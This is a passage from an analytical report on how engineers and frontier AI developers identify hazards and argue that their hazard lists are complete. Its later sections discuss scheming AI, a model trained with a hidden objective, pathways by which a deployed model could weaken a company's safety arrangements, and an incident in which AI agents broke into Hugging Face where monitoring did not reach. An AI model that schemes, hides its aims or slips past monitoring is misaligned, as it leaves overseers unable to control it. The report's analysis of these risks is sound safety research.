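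Arup added dampers, which raise ζ and therefore N, at a cost of about £5 million, and the bridge reopened in 2002. While looking for an explanation, the engineers had found that other bridges had swayed in the same way. Fujino and colleagues had described one in Japan in 1993, but their paper appeared in an earthquake engineering journal. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, although the dampers work whichever explanation is right. Belykh and colleagues argued in 2021 that the sway can begin before people fall into step, contrary to the usual explanation.

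### Why analysts left these failures out

Most of the cases have more than one cause. For each case, the table gives the cause that seems to best explain why the hazard was missed, and what might have revealed it beforehand. Readers could reasonably classify some cases differently.

| Case | Main cause of the omission | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Science not yet known: the fatigue life of pressure cabins | Fatigue tests on whole, unused cabins, with a large safety factor |
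| Aloha 243 | Science not yet known: how fast small cracks join up | Tests on old, corroded aircraft; full inspection of the joints |
| British Airways 777 | Science not yet known: sticky ice that comes loose all at once | Long tests at moderate temperatures with changing fuel flow |
| TGN1412 | Science not yet known: which human cells the drug would activate | Probably nothing routine, but a lower dose would have limited the harm |
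| Tacoma Narrows | Knowledge held in another field: flutter | A reviewer from aeronautics, or a wind-tunnel test |
| Ronan Point | Interaction between parts: one wall held up a whole corner | Asking what happens if any one wall fails |
| Millennium Bridge | Interaction between parts: a sound bridge and people walking normally | A wider search of published work, or a test with a crowd |
| 737 MAX | Wrong assumption about people | Simulator tests with the real fault and all its alarms |
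| A320 | Change to a working system | Repeating the checks for bit flips on the new version |
| Drugs after approval | Change of scale and use | Larger trials for some harms; only wide use for the rarest |

Better analysis is most likely to catch a failure caused by a change to a working system, because engineers know they are changing something and already have a list of hazards to review. The difficulty is deciding how much of the analysis to repeat. Ronan Point and Tacoma Narrows also involved a change of scale, but it happened gradually over a series of buildings and bridges, so there was no obvious point at which to redo the analysis.

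Wrong assumptions about people are fairly easy to test once someone has written them down. Boeing could have put ordinary pilots in a simulator with the fault. An assumption is harder to test when nobody realises they have made it. The designers of the Millennium Bridge treated walkers as a load, like traffic, and it probably did not occur to them that walkers would react to the bridge's movement.

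Analysts can search for interactions with a method such as STPA, or by removing each part in turn and asking what happens. Ronan Point's designers could have done the latter in an afternoon. But neither search would have found the sway of a footbridge in a model that left out the walkers' sense of balance.

When another field already has the missing knowledge, the obvious remedy is to bring in outsiders. An aerodynamicist would quite likely have recognised Moisseiff's problem. But an outside reviewer of the Millennium Bridge would have needed to know of one particular kind of paper, which is much easier to find after learning that the bridge swayed.

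Better desk analysis is least likely to reveal a hazard when the science is missing, because analysts have no reason to look for it. Testing can still help. The Royal Aircraft Establishment found the Comet's weakness within weeks of putting a whole aircraft in a tank, and de Havilland could have run a similar test earlier. The 777 and TGN1412 failures were harder to find by testing, because somebody would have had to choose the unusual conditions that produce them. Both were put through tests that looked demanding. The 777 tests used very cold fuel, although the danger was at moderate temperatures, and the TGN1412 tests gave monkeys very large doses, although the danger was in a human cell type.

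When nobody knows enough to foresee a failure, an industry has to learn from failures in service. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that airliners are safe mainly because of this learning, and less because of the tests and models that regulators officially rely on. Manufacturers build large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, study their failures closely, and change their designs slowly, so most of what they learn still applies to the next model. He thinks nuclear engineers cannot do the same, because there are too few reactors and their designs vary too much.

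### The accidents that did not happen

Like Toulouse and Buncefield, these cases cannot show how often hazard analysis fails, because a hazard that designers foresaw and prevented leaves no accident to study. Wind-tunnel tests have presumably stopped some bridges from fluttering since 1940, but nobody has counted the collapses they prevented. A collection of famous accidents would look much the same whether analysts miss one hazard in five or one in five thousand.

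The selection also distorts the mix of causes. Hazards that a good analysis catches easily are the most likely to be missing from the record, so difficult cases such as the 777 are probably over-represented. Hindsight, by contrast, makes failures look easier to foresee. After an accident, investigators search old papers for warnings and often find one. Nobody searches for old warnings about things that never went wrong, so the warning before an accident looks clearer than it was at the time.

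The drug study avoids much of this problem because Downing and colleagues included the 151 drugs with no safety event. They could therefore report that about one in three new American drugs of that decade had a serious safety action after approval. The inquiries above provide no comparable rate for bridges or airliners, since each investigated something that had already failed.

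## Can a good process justify confidence in the list of hazards?

A developer cannot check its list of hazards against accidents that have not happened yet. According to *Identifying hazards*, guidance on robots and other autonomous systems from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Developers should instead show "sufficient confidence" in it through the way they looked for hazards. Brainstorming and checklists are often enough when a robot takes over a well-understood task in a closed environment, but open environments and new kinds of behaviour call for more.

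*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) turns this position into a template. The main claim is that the developer has identified all hazardous scenarios. It rests on the claims that the analysts searched well and that somebody then checked the result. The analysts search by finding each point where the system makes a decision, then combining what is true at that moment, how the system represents it, and what the system could do. For example, a delivery robot that meets an object in its path can carry on, slow down, go round it or stop. If the robot has not detected the object, carrying on leads to a collision.

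Listing combinations explicitly makes gaps easy to see. For example, the published extract of the robot's table has no row for the robot reacting to an object that isn't there. The same guidance covers this mistake for a car, though, which might stop for a nonexistent cyclist and be hit from behind.

The template splits the first claim into two parts, that the analysts examined the right decisions and that they considered the right interactions with the environment. The evidence for both is the same report, which the analysts wrote themselves, so the support is less independent than it looks. Most of the independent support has to come from the check, which can be a review by a qualified outsider or further analysis such as simulation. The York team accepts that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, and asks developers to make the unidentified part as small as possible.

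### An argument in six steps

A fuller argument from process would have six steps. A reviewer needs to know what would count against each step, because evidence that nothing could contradict provides little support.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The methods suit the system | Reasons for choosing each method, and the subjects it leaves out | A known hazard of a similar system that the methods could not have found |
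| The team is competent and varied | People who build, operate and maintain the system took part, and the record includes their objections | A group that works with the system had no part, or nobody disagreed about anything |
| Several methods searched independently | Separate lists from separate descriptions of the system, with a count of the overlap | Every method started from the same diagram |
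| The list covers past incidents and reference lists | The share of past incidents on the list before the analysts looked them up | An incident or reference entry that applies to the system but is not on the list |
| Outsiders reviewed the list | What the reviewers read, how long they had, and what changed as a result | Reviewers who lacked access or had a reason to approve |
| The team stopped for a stated reason | A rule written before the search, and results that meet it | The deadline arrived |

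A list of job titles does little to support the second step. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a hypothetical safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether some equipment will work in a certain kind of flight, nobody knows, and the project managers never follow it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too much to do, but isn't sure this matters and keeps quiet. The minutes would show a well-qualified team with no outstanding concerns.

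A better record would include half-formed worries. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whoever decides on deployment should keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. It also treats a feeling of unease as a reason to look for a specific doubt.

Using several methods helps only if they can fail in different ways. The two teams at the London clinic used different methods, but both worked from a diagram that left out family doctors. Hawkins and colleagues' paper on the insulin pump recommends checking whether several lines of argument share an underlying weakness. This matters more as developers hand parts of the work to AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models as the panel of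 experts who estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Others can then reproduce the estimate, but similar models may share the same blind spot.

Analysts can use past accidents to test how well they search for hazards, provided they write their list before reading the accident reports. The share of accidents the list already covers is then a rough measure of how well they search. If they read the reports first, they can copy every accident onto the list, so the match is not evidence of a good search.

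Reference lists prompt analysts to consider subjects outside their own field. Leong and colleagues reviewed writing on more than 30 safety topics and sorted the causes under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The entries range from fatigue and role conflict to corrosion and political pressure. Leong and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they warn against relying on it too much. A list like this might have prompted Moisseiff to consult an aerodynamicist, but it would not have revealed how ice behaves in a fuel pipe before anyone had studied it.

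The last step, deciding when to stop, gets the least attention. Hawkins and colleagues point out that analysts could often keep gathering evidence forever, so somebody has to judge when to tolerate a remaining gap. They ask whether the effort spent on the gap is in proportion to its risk. This works for a gap that the analysts know about, such as a test they did not run, but nobody can compare effort and risk for a hazard that is not on the list. A rule based on results is easier to check. For example, a team might continue until two different methods in a row find no new hazard that could kill someone. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software set out how much work a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough.

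### Where does an unknown doubt go?

Safety engineers have developed several ways to organise doubts about a safety case. All of them help with doubts that somebody has raised, but they differ in how they deal with any that have gone unraised.

Hawkins and colleagues put doubts about the safety argument in a separate confidence argument. For an important step in the safety argument, the developer gives reasons to believe it, identifies the gaps in the evidence, and argues that the remaining gaps are acceptable. Reviewers can then see where evidence is missing and look for problems there. But the claim that the developer has identified the gaps is itself a completeness claim, so it raises the same problem as the claim that all hazards have been identified. Attention can also easily shift away from the list of hazards. In the insulin pump example, the confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues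 work out in detail is for the pump's design document instead, and it includes the possibility that a word processor corrupted the file.

Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed, begins with the doubts. Analysts list the reasons why a claim might fail, called defeaters, and become more confident as they remove them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, which are easy to illustrate with the claim that a pump's hazard list is complete:

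- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, such as a chemical in the tube that nobody listed.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a workshop record that someone wrote from memory a month later.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. Two teams may have produced the same list, but if they used the same diagram, their agreement does not show that the list is complete.

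Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters (doubts about the argument) out of the number identified. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this leaves open how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. The score also leaves out any doubt that nobody has raised. A team that thinks of three doubts and resolves them all scores higher than a team that thinks of 40 and resolves 36, even though the second team has probably examined its list of hazards far more thoroughly.

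*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets a stricter standard, called indefeasibility. The developer must have dealt with every identified doubt, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Small doubts can stay if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this standard would rule out every safety case for a new technology, because there may always be such doubts. In practice, they ask for a search thorough enough to persuade the people with a stake in the decision.

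Assurance 2.0 makes the unknown doubts visible. An argument that goes through a list of hazards needs a side-claim, supported by its own evidence, that the list is complete. If that evidence is missing, Bloomfield and Rushby would have the developer write "something missing here" there, or add an entry for "other doubts", and leave it unsupported. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has a similar entry for the doubt that "certain hazards have not been treated". Nobody can fully resolve such an entry, but it shows a regulator where the argument has a gap.

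The entry does not show how large the gap is, and simple arithmetic suggests that its size matters a great deal. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Now suppose that one of the seven is the completeness of a hazard list, and that the developer is 80% confident in it and 99.9% confident in each of the other six. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.8 × 0.999⁶, or about 79.5%. Even perfect evidence for the other six would raise it only to 80%.

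The multiplication assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. It also requires a number for the list's completeness, and a figure like 80% would usually be a guess. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements. They cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, which found that all 12 could produce implausible results.

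### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft finished refuelling in the air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had two fire warnings. The aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a pipe at about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

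The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

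The hazard list for the Nimrod included the fire hazard from the hot pipe, as Hazard H73. People still often cite the Nimrod as a case where the analysts missed the fatal hazard, and Haddon-Cave himself wrote that the safety case missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73 and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but at the handover meetings it gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". The risk was underappreciated, so a longer list would not have saved the aircraft.

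The Nimrod is still a serious problem for arguments from process, because the process looked respectable. BAE Systems, which built the aircraft, had analysed it, the customer had accepted the analysis, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed it off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. According to Chapter 13 of the review, managers had not monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed earlier failures of the hot-air ducts. One duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

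In an earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave said that those involved also assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown safely for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise. Auditors across the military tended to check whether people had followed the process, and seldom whether the contents were right.

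Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft have a major part in it, and that everyone call them "risk cases", so that nobody starts by assuming safety. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want outsiders to look for flaws, and both recommendations can be followed if insiders write the list and outsiders challenge it. The outsiders at QinetiQ held the role of reviewer without doing the work, so the table above includes questions about what the reviewers read and what changed as a result.

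### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson's objection to safety cases applies even when everyone is diligent. She argued in a 2011 paper that people look for evidence that supports their goal and interpret what they find in its favour, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for different evidence than engineers asked to show that it is unsafe, and will read the same evidence differently. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies".

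Confirmation bias affects a hazard list through many small decisions. An analyst who hopes the list is finished has to decide, many times a day, whether a new idea is credible and whether it is really new or just a version of an existing entry. If most of these decisions go against adding an entry, the list ends up too short, even though each decision is easy to defend.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a second team write a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. This team has the easier task because it needs only one strong defeater, which for a completeness claim is one credible missing hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby see a risk that a wholly independent team may raise irrelevant doubts, but a developer can quickly dismiss an irrelevant hazard and record why.

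The developer could also pay the second team for each omission it finds, as software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. This gives some people a reason to hope the list is incomplete. The payment should depend on the severity of the omission, or the team will submit many trivial ones. Outside researchers have published a critical review of a Google DeepMind safety case without such payments.

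Countercases are a reasonable reply to Leveson, but Bloomfield and Rushby said in 2020 that the idea still needed evaluation in practice. Countercases also correct only for people's motives. The people who tested TGN1412 may well have been too hopeful, but a hostile reviewer probably would not have known that the crucial cells differ between humans and monkeys either.

### Work that could not have changed anyone's mind

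Drew Rae and Rob Alexander also objected, in a 2017 paper, that some safety activities make people more confident without telling them anything about whether the system is safe. They called this probative blindness. The sign-off of the Nimrod safety case is an example. It reassured people, but it was worthless as evidence because QinetiQ's representatives had not read the reports and would have signed whatever the reports contained.

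Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a way of weighing evidence that makes this objection precise. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure of its weight, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. It is 1 when the evidence could appear only if the claim were true, and 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way.

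Suppose the claim is that a list includes every serious hazard, and the evidence is that a reviewer found nothing to add. If the list is complete, the reviewer would find nothing to add 95% of the time and raise a false alarm the other 5%. If the list is incomplete and the reviewer only skims it, the reviewer might still find nothing to add 85% of the time. The weight is then 0.10 / 1.80, or about 0.06, and someone who began with even odds that the list was complete should now be about 53% confident. If a more careful reviewer would miss the hazard only 30% of the time, the weight is 0.65 / 1.25, or 0.52, and confidence should rise to 76%. The safety case could describe both reviews with the same sentence, that an independent reviewer found no further hazards.

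To know which kind of review it has, a developer needs to estimate how often its reviewers miss hazards. It could delete some real hazards from a copy of the list and count how many the reviewers restore. If they restore 14 out of 20, they miss about 30% of hazards of that sort. They probably miss a larger share of unlisted hazards, because somebody had already found each of the deleted ones, and those that nobody has found are likely to be harder to find.

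An easier precaution is to write down, before each activity, what result would delay the release or change the design. If nobody can name one, the activity may still be useful for training or for meeting a legal duty, but it should not count as evidence that the list is complete.

Some process evidence may also be losing its value. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. AI models can now produce coherent safety documents for a system that no one at the company understands well, so a 200-page hazard analysis may no longer be proof that somebody spent months thinking about hazards.

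### What a safety case can claim

Evidence of a good process can show that a developer was diligent. A regulator has reason to care about this because a company that searched honestly and recorded its doubts will probably respond better when a new hazard appears. But diligent people still miss hazards, and their diligence is a poor basis for estimating how many.

Process evidence can support a claim about the miss rate only if somebody has measured how well the same process performs. Suppose a manufacturer used one procedure on three earlier pumps, and the original lists contained 34 of the 40 hazards now known for those pumps. It can then claim that the procedure found 85% of the known hazards, which is more useful to a regulator than a claim to have identified all credible hazards. A competitor whose procedure found 60% would have a weaker case, even with a better-qualified team and a longer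 report.

The 85% applies to the fourth pump to the extent that its hazards resemble those of the first three. A pump with a larger battery probably has similar hazards, but one that uses a new AI model to set the dose may fail in ways that the procedure has never been tested on.

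## How do frontier AI developers identify hazards, and what do reviewers find missing?

Frontier AI developers look for hazards mostly by asking experts. When Mylius read the developers' published safety frameworks in 2025, he found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it watches for and what it will do about them. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first element they share is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. Developers build their main tests around these thresholds, so the choice of risk categories matters as much as the hazard list does for an infusion pump.

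### How three developers choose their categories

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) explains most fully how a developer chooses which hazards to cover. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each and uses these as its thresholds. The thresholds fall into four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind says it also considers a wide range of other risks, drawing on internal taxonomies, its own experts and outside research, and keeps checking whether to add a domain.

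DeepMind's decision rule is narrower than its search for hazards. DeepMind accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of the thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to a severe risk scenario. This inability argument covers only the scenarios that DeepMind foresaw.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 revision tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI puts less understood dangers in separate "Research Categories" while it develops threat models and tests for them. Nobody can measure a danger that nobody has described, so a new kind of hazard can never start out in a tracked category. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that only the cyber category triggers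 safeguards against misalignment, so in that version, whether OpenAI had to guard against a misaligned model depended on the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The research threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Anthropic writes that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and leaves other concerns to its usage policy, its research on societal impacts and separate documents for regulators.

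| Developer | Main risk categories | Basis for the choice | Provision for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Continuing search for new domains; Google's wider safety practices |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Five criteria, all of which a risk must meet | Research Categories; other safety work |
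| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); misaligned AI; automated research | The catastrophic risks it gives highest priority | Usage policy; research on societal impacts |

The lists overlap a lot, but only DeepMind's has a category for manipulation, and Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks. The developers did not search independently. DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as part of the discussion that informed its own. It would therefore be a mistake to use capture-recapture to estimate the number of missing categories.

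A single company can also define catastrophic risk in more than one way. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older framework may use a different definition of catastrophic risk. A reviewer checking whether OpenAI has identified all catastrophic risks therefore has to ask which definition applies.

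Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must now state the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can check whether the company applied them consistently. When Anthropic commissions an external review, it asks reviewers to comment on whether the information is adequate, how rigorous the analysis is, where they disagree, and how to reduce the identified risks. A reviewer could raise a missing risk under one of these headings, but none is specifically about missing risks.

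### The case for a short list

Developers have a reasonable argument for concentrating on a few severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a high threshold for the risks it covers so that the worst ones get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", while other safety work covers lesser harms. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Good tests for a single threshold take a lot of expert time, and a long list of hazards can be worse than a short one if nobody finishes working through it, as happened with the Nimrod.

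A short list can also cover most of the danger, even if it omits most of the hazards. To know whether it does, a developer needs some estimate of the expected loss from unlisted hazards, and none of the three frameworks includes one.

Concentrating effort also depends on ranking the dangers correctly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since widened the monitoring and wants an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". DeepMind's April revision also softened its cut-off by adding a lower tier of thresholds, in two of its four domains, for significant harms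 that fall short of severe.

### Capabilities get more attention than settings

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and listed the problems that remain unsolved. They found that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover less systematically its affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) and the setting where people use it. A model that answers questions in a chat window poses different hazards from the same model with permission to change code on a hospital's servers.

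DeepMind's framework considers affordances when identifying risks, but its rule for accepting a risk starts from capability levels. After assessing a model, DeepMind fully assesses a later version only if that version has gained meaningful abilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion, so connecting an unchanged model to a new system does not trigger a full reassessment. DeepMind does try to test models with the kinds of tools it expects people to add, which helps with the uses it can predict.

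Many harms appear only after another company has built a model into its own product. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have no standard way to list the components such a product depends on, or to record who is responsible for the connections between them. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Developers who want a longer list of hazards can start from a published taxonomy of AI risks, such as the AI Risk Repository, the AI Risk Atlas or the top-ten list from the security organisation OWASP. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett recommended taxonomies in 2023 as a way to reduce blind spots, but warned that a taxonomy with no data behind it may give a misleading sense of completeness. Even a taxonomy that covers every published risk will omit hazards that nobody has written about.

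AI incident databases provide some data, but many rely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues point out that people may report the incidents that attract the most attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most harmful. The databases also cannot include kinds of incidents that have not happened yet.

These criticisms come from reading documents and earlier research, so they do not measure how many hazards developers miss. One co-author of the review, Anna Wisakanto, has also proposed an alternative method. The authors say they may have found few open problems in some areas because nobody has explored those areas well enough to describe their problems. Developers could apply the same caution to any risk category with few entries.

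### Filtering by severity before listing

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that developers have not settled what counts as a hazard. Their example is goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards the wrong goal. Safety engineers would list this as a hazard and then rate how likely and how severe its consequences are. Much work on frontier AI safety cases considers only catastrophic harm, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazard only when it causes that much harm, and who decides whether it counts as one.

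This objection is stronger than it may look. If analysts leave out a hazard without recording why, reviewers cannot challenge that judgement, whether the analysts thought the hazard too mild or not credible. Listing mild hazards with a one-line reason for setting each aside would take little effort and would show reviewers what the analysts had considered.

The York authors also object that most of these safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. The York authors contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Analysts who start earlier can examine choices about training data and methods, and keep a hazard log from the first design until the system goes out of use.

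Their worked example has the same weakness as the cases they criticise. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the supporting argument covers only two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. They offer it as an illustration, but a real case with this structure would also need to show that no other hazardous event could lead to catastrophic impact.

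### Six reviewers and one safety case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was not able to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what setting it is in.
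2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The test results all support the second premise. The first premise is a completeness claim, because it means every path to severe harm requires both abilities. A single path that doesn't require both would refute it, whatever the test results.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined DeepMind's argument. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, a combined total of roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which requires every credible doubt to be resolved. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

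The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then built their own model of the system, brainstormed ways an AI model used inside a company could lead to severe harm, and worked out four in detail. They also developed three countercases.

There were two kinds of pathway. In the first, a model already in use weakens the company's safety arrangements, or employees come to rely on it too much, and a later model causes harm that those arrangements would have prevented. In the second, a model causes harm directly, either because it is misaligned or because people mistakenly let it operate under unsafe conditions. The reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

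They supported this with two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code. Within 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders to the stock market, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without stealth, because someone had privileged access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

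The CrowdStrike case is a better counterexample than the Knight Capital case. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount.

Both events were accidents, but they are relevant to a safety case about deliberate scheming because Phuong and colleagues inferred the need for exceptional stealth from the claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike's employees were presumably under normal oversight. The reviewers found that the safety case supported this claim with only a short analogy to how companies supervise their staff, although it labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples".

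The counterexamples show that the first premise needed better support, so the tests established less than they seemed to. This doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers' pathways are possibilities from a brainstorm, and their plausibility is only weak evidence of how likely they are.

DeepMind already knew about some of the missing risks. Its framework covered misuse, AI research and misalignment. The reviewers pointed out that this leaves out combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. It also leaves out mistakes, and problems that arise when many AI systems interact. DeepMind researchers had described both in another 2025 paper. Somebody needed to compare the company's own documents and state which safety case, if any, covered each risk, because a longer search would not have fixed this gap.

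The scope of the case was unclear in other ways too. It covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. Analysts cannot show that they have listed all of a system's hazards without defining the system.

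The reviewers recommend that anyone in their position draw up pathways independently, compare them with the developer's and examine every difference. They could do only part of this because DeepMind had not published its hazard analysis, if it had one. Instead, they compared their pathways with the theory behind the safety case. Without a second list to compare with their own, they could not estimate how many hazards either they or DeepMind had missed.

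The review shows that outsiders can test a completeness claim with relatively little effort. It took four person-months, far less than developing a frontier model takes, and its strongest objection came from a well-known accident. The review was possible only because Phuong and colleagues had written down their reasoning. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit, and a vaguer document would have given them less to refute.

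DeepMind's April 2026 framework still relies on the same two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. It has a threshold for them, and a model below all the framework's thresholds counts as an acceptable risk. A pathway to harm that needs neither ability would not trigger that threshold, so DeepMind would have to catch it in some other way.

### Do the proposed remedies find more?

Researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to widen the search for hazards. The evidence that these methods find additional hazards is limited, and most of it comes from settings unlike a frontier AI company.

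In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed list of dangers and record whatever surprises them. A threshold test can reveal only whether a model has an ability that somebody thought to test for. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. This shows that open-ended testing can reveal a problem that is not on the testers' list, but these teams had reason to suspect a problem. Testers also have to recognise strange behaviour, and they can observe the model only in the situations they try.

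Outsiders with good access may do better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Whether they find risks outside OpenAI's categories will depend partly on how widely they are free to look.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose starting from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields and affordances, instead of a list of feared outcomes. For each aspect, analysts ask how it could lead to harm, then trace the chain of causes forwards and backwards. Suppose a company's AI assistant can issue refunds. An analyst who starts from that permission might think of fraud, an error repeated across thousands of accounts, or a customer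 who manipulates the assistant, while one who starts from "cyberattack" might think only of the fraud.

This approach addresses the neglect of affordances and settings. Wisakanto and colleagues describe it as sampling the space of hazards, which is more modest than claiming to cover it. To test whether it works better than an ordinary expert workshop, researchers could give two teams the same AI product and compare the hazards they list, as Potts and colleagues did at the London clinic.

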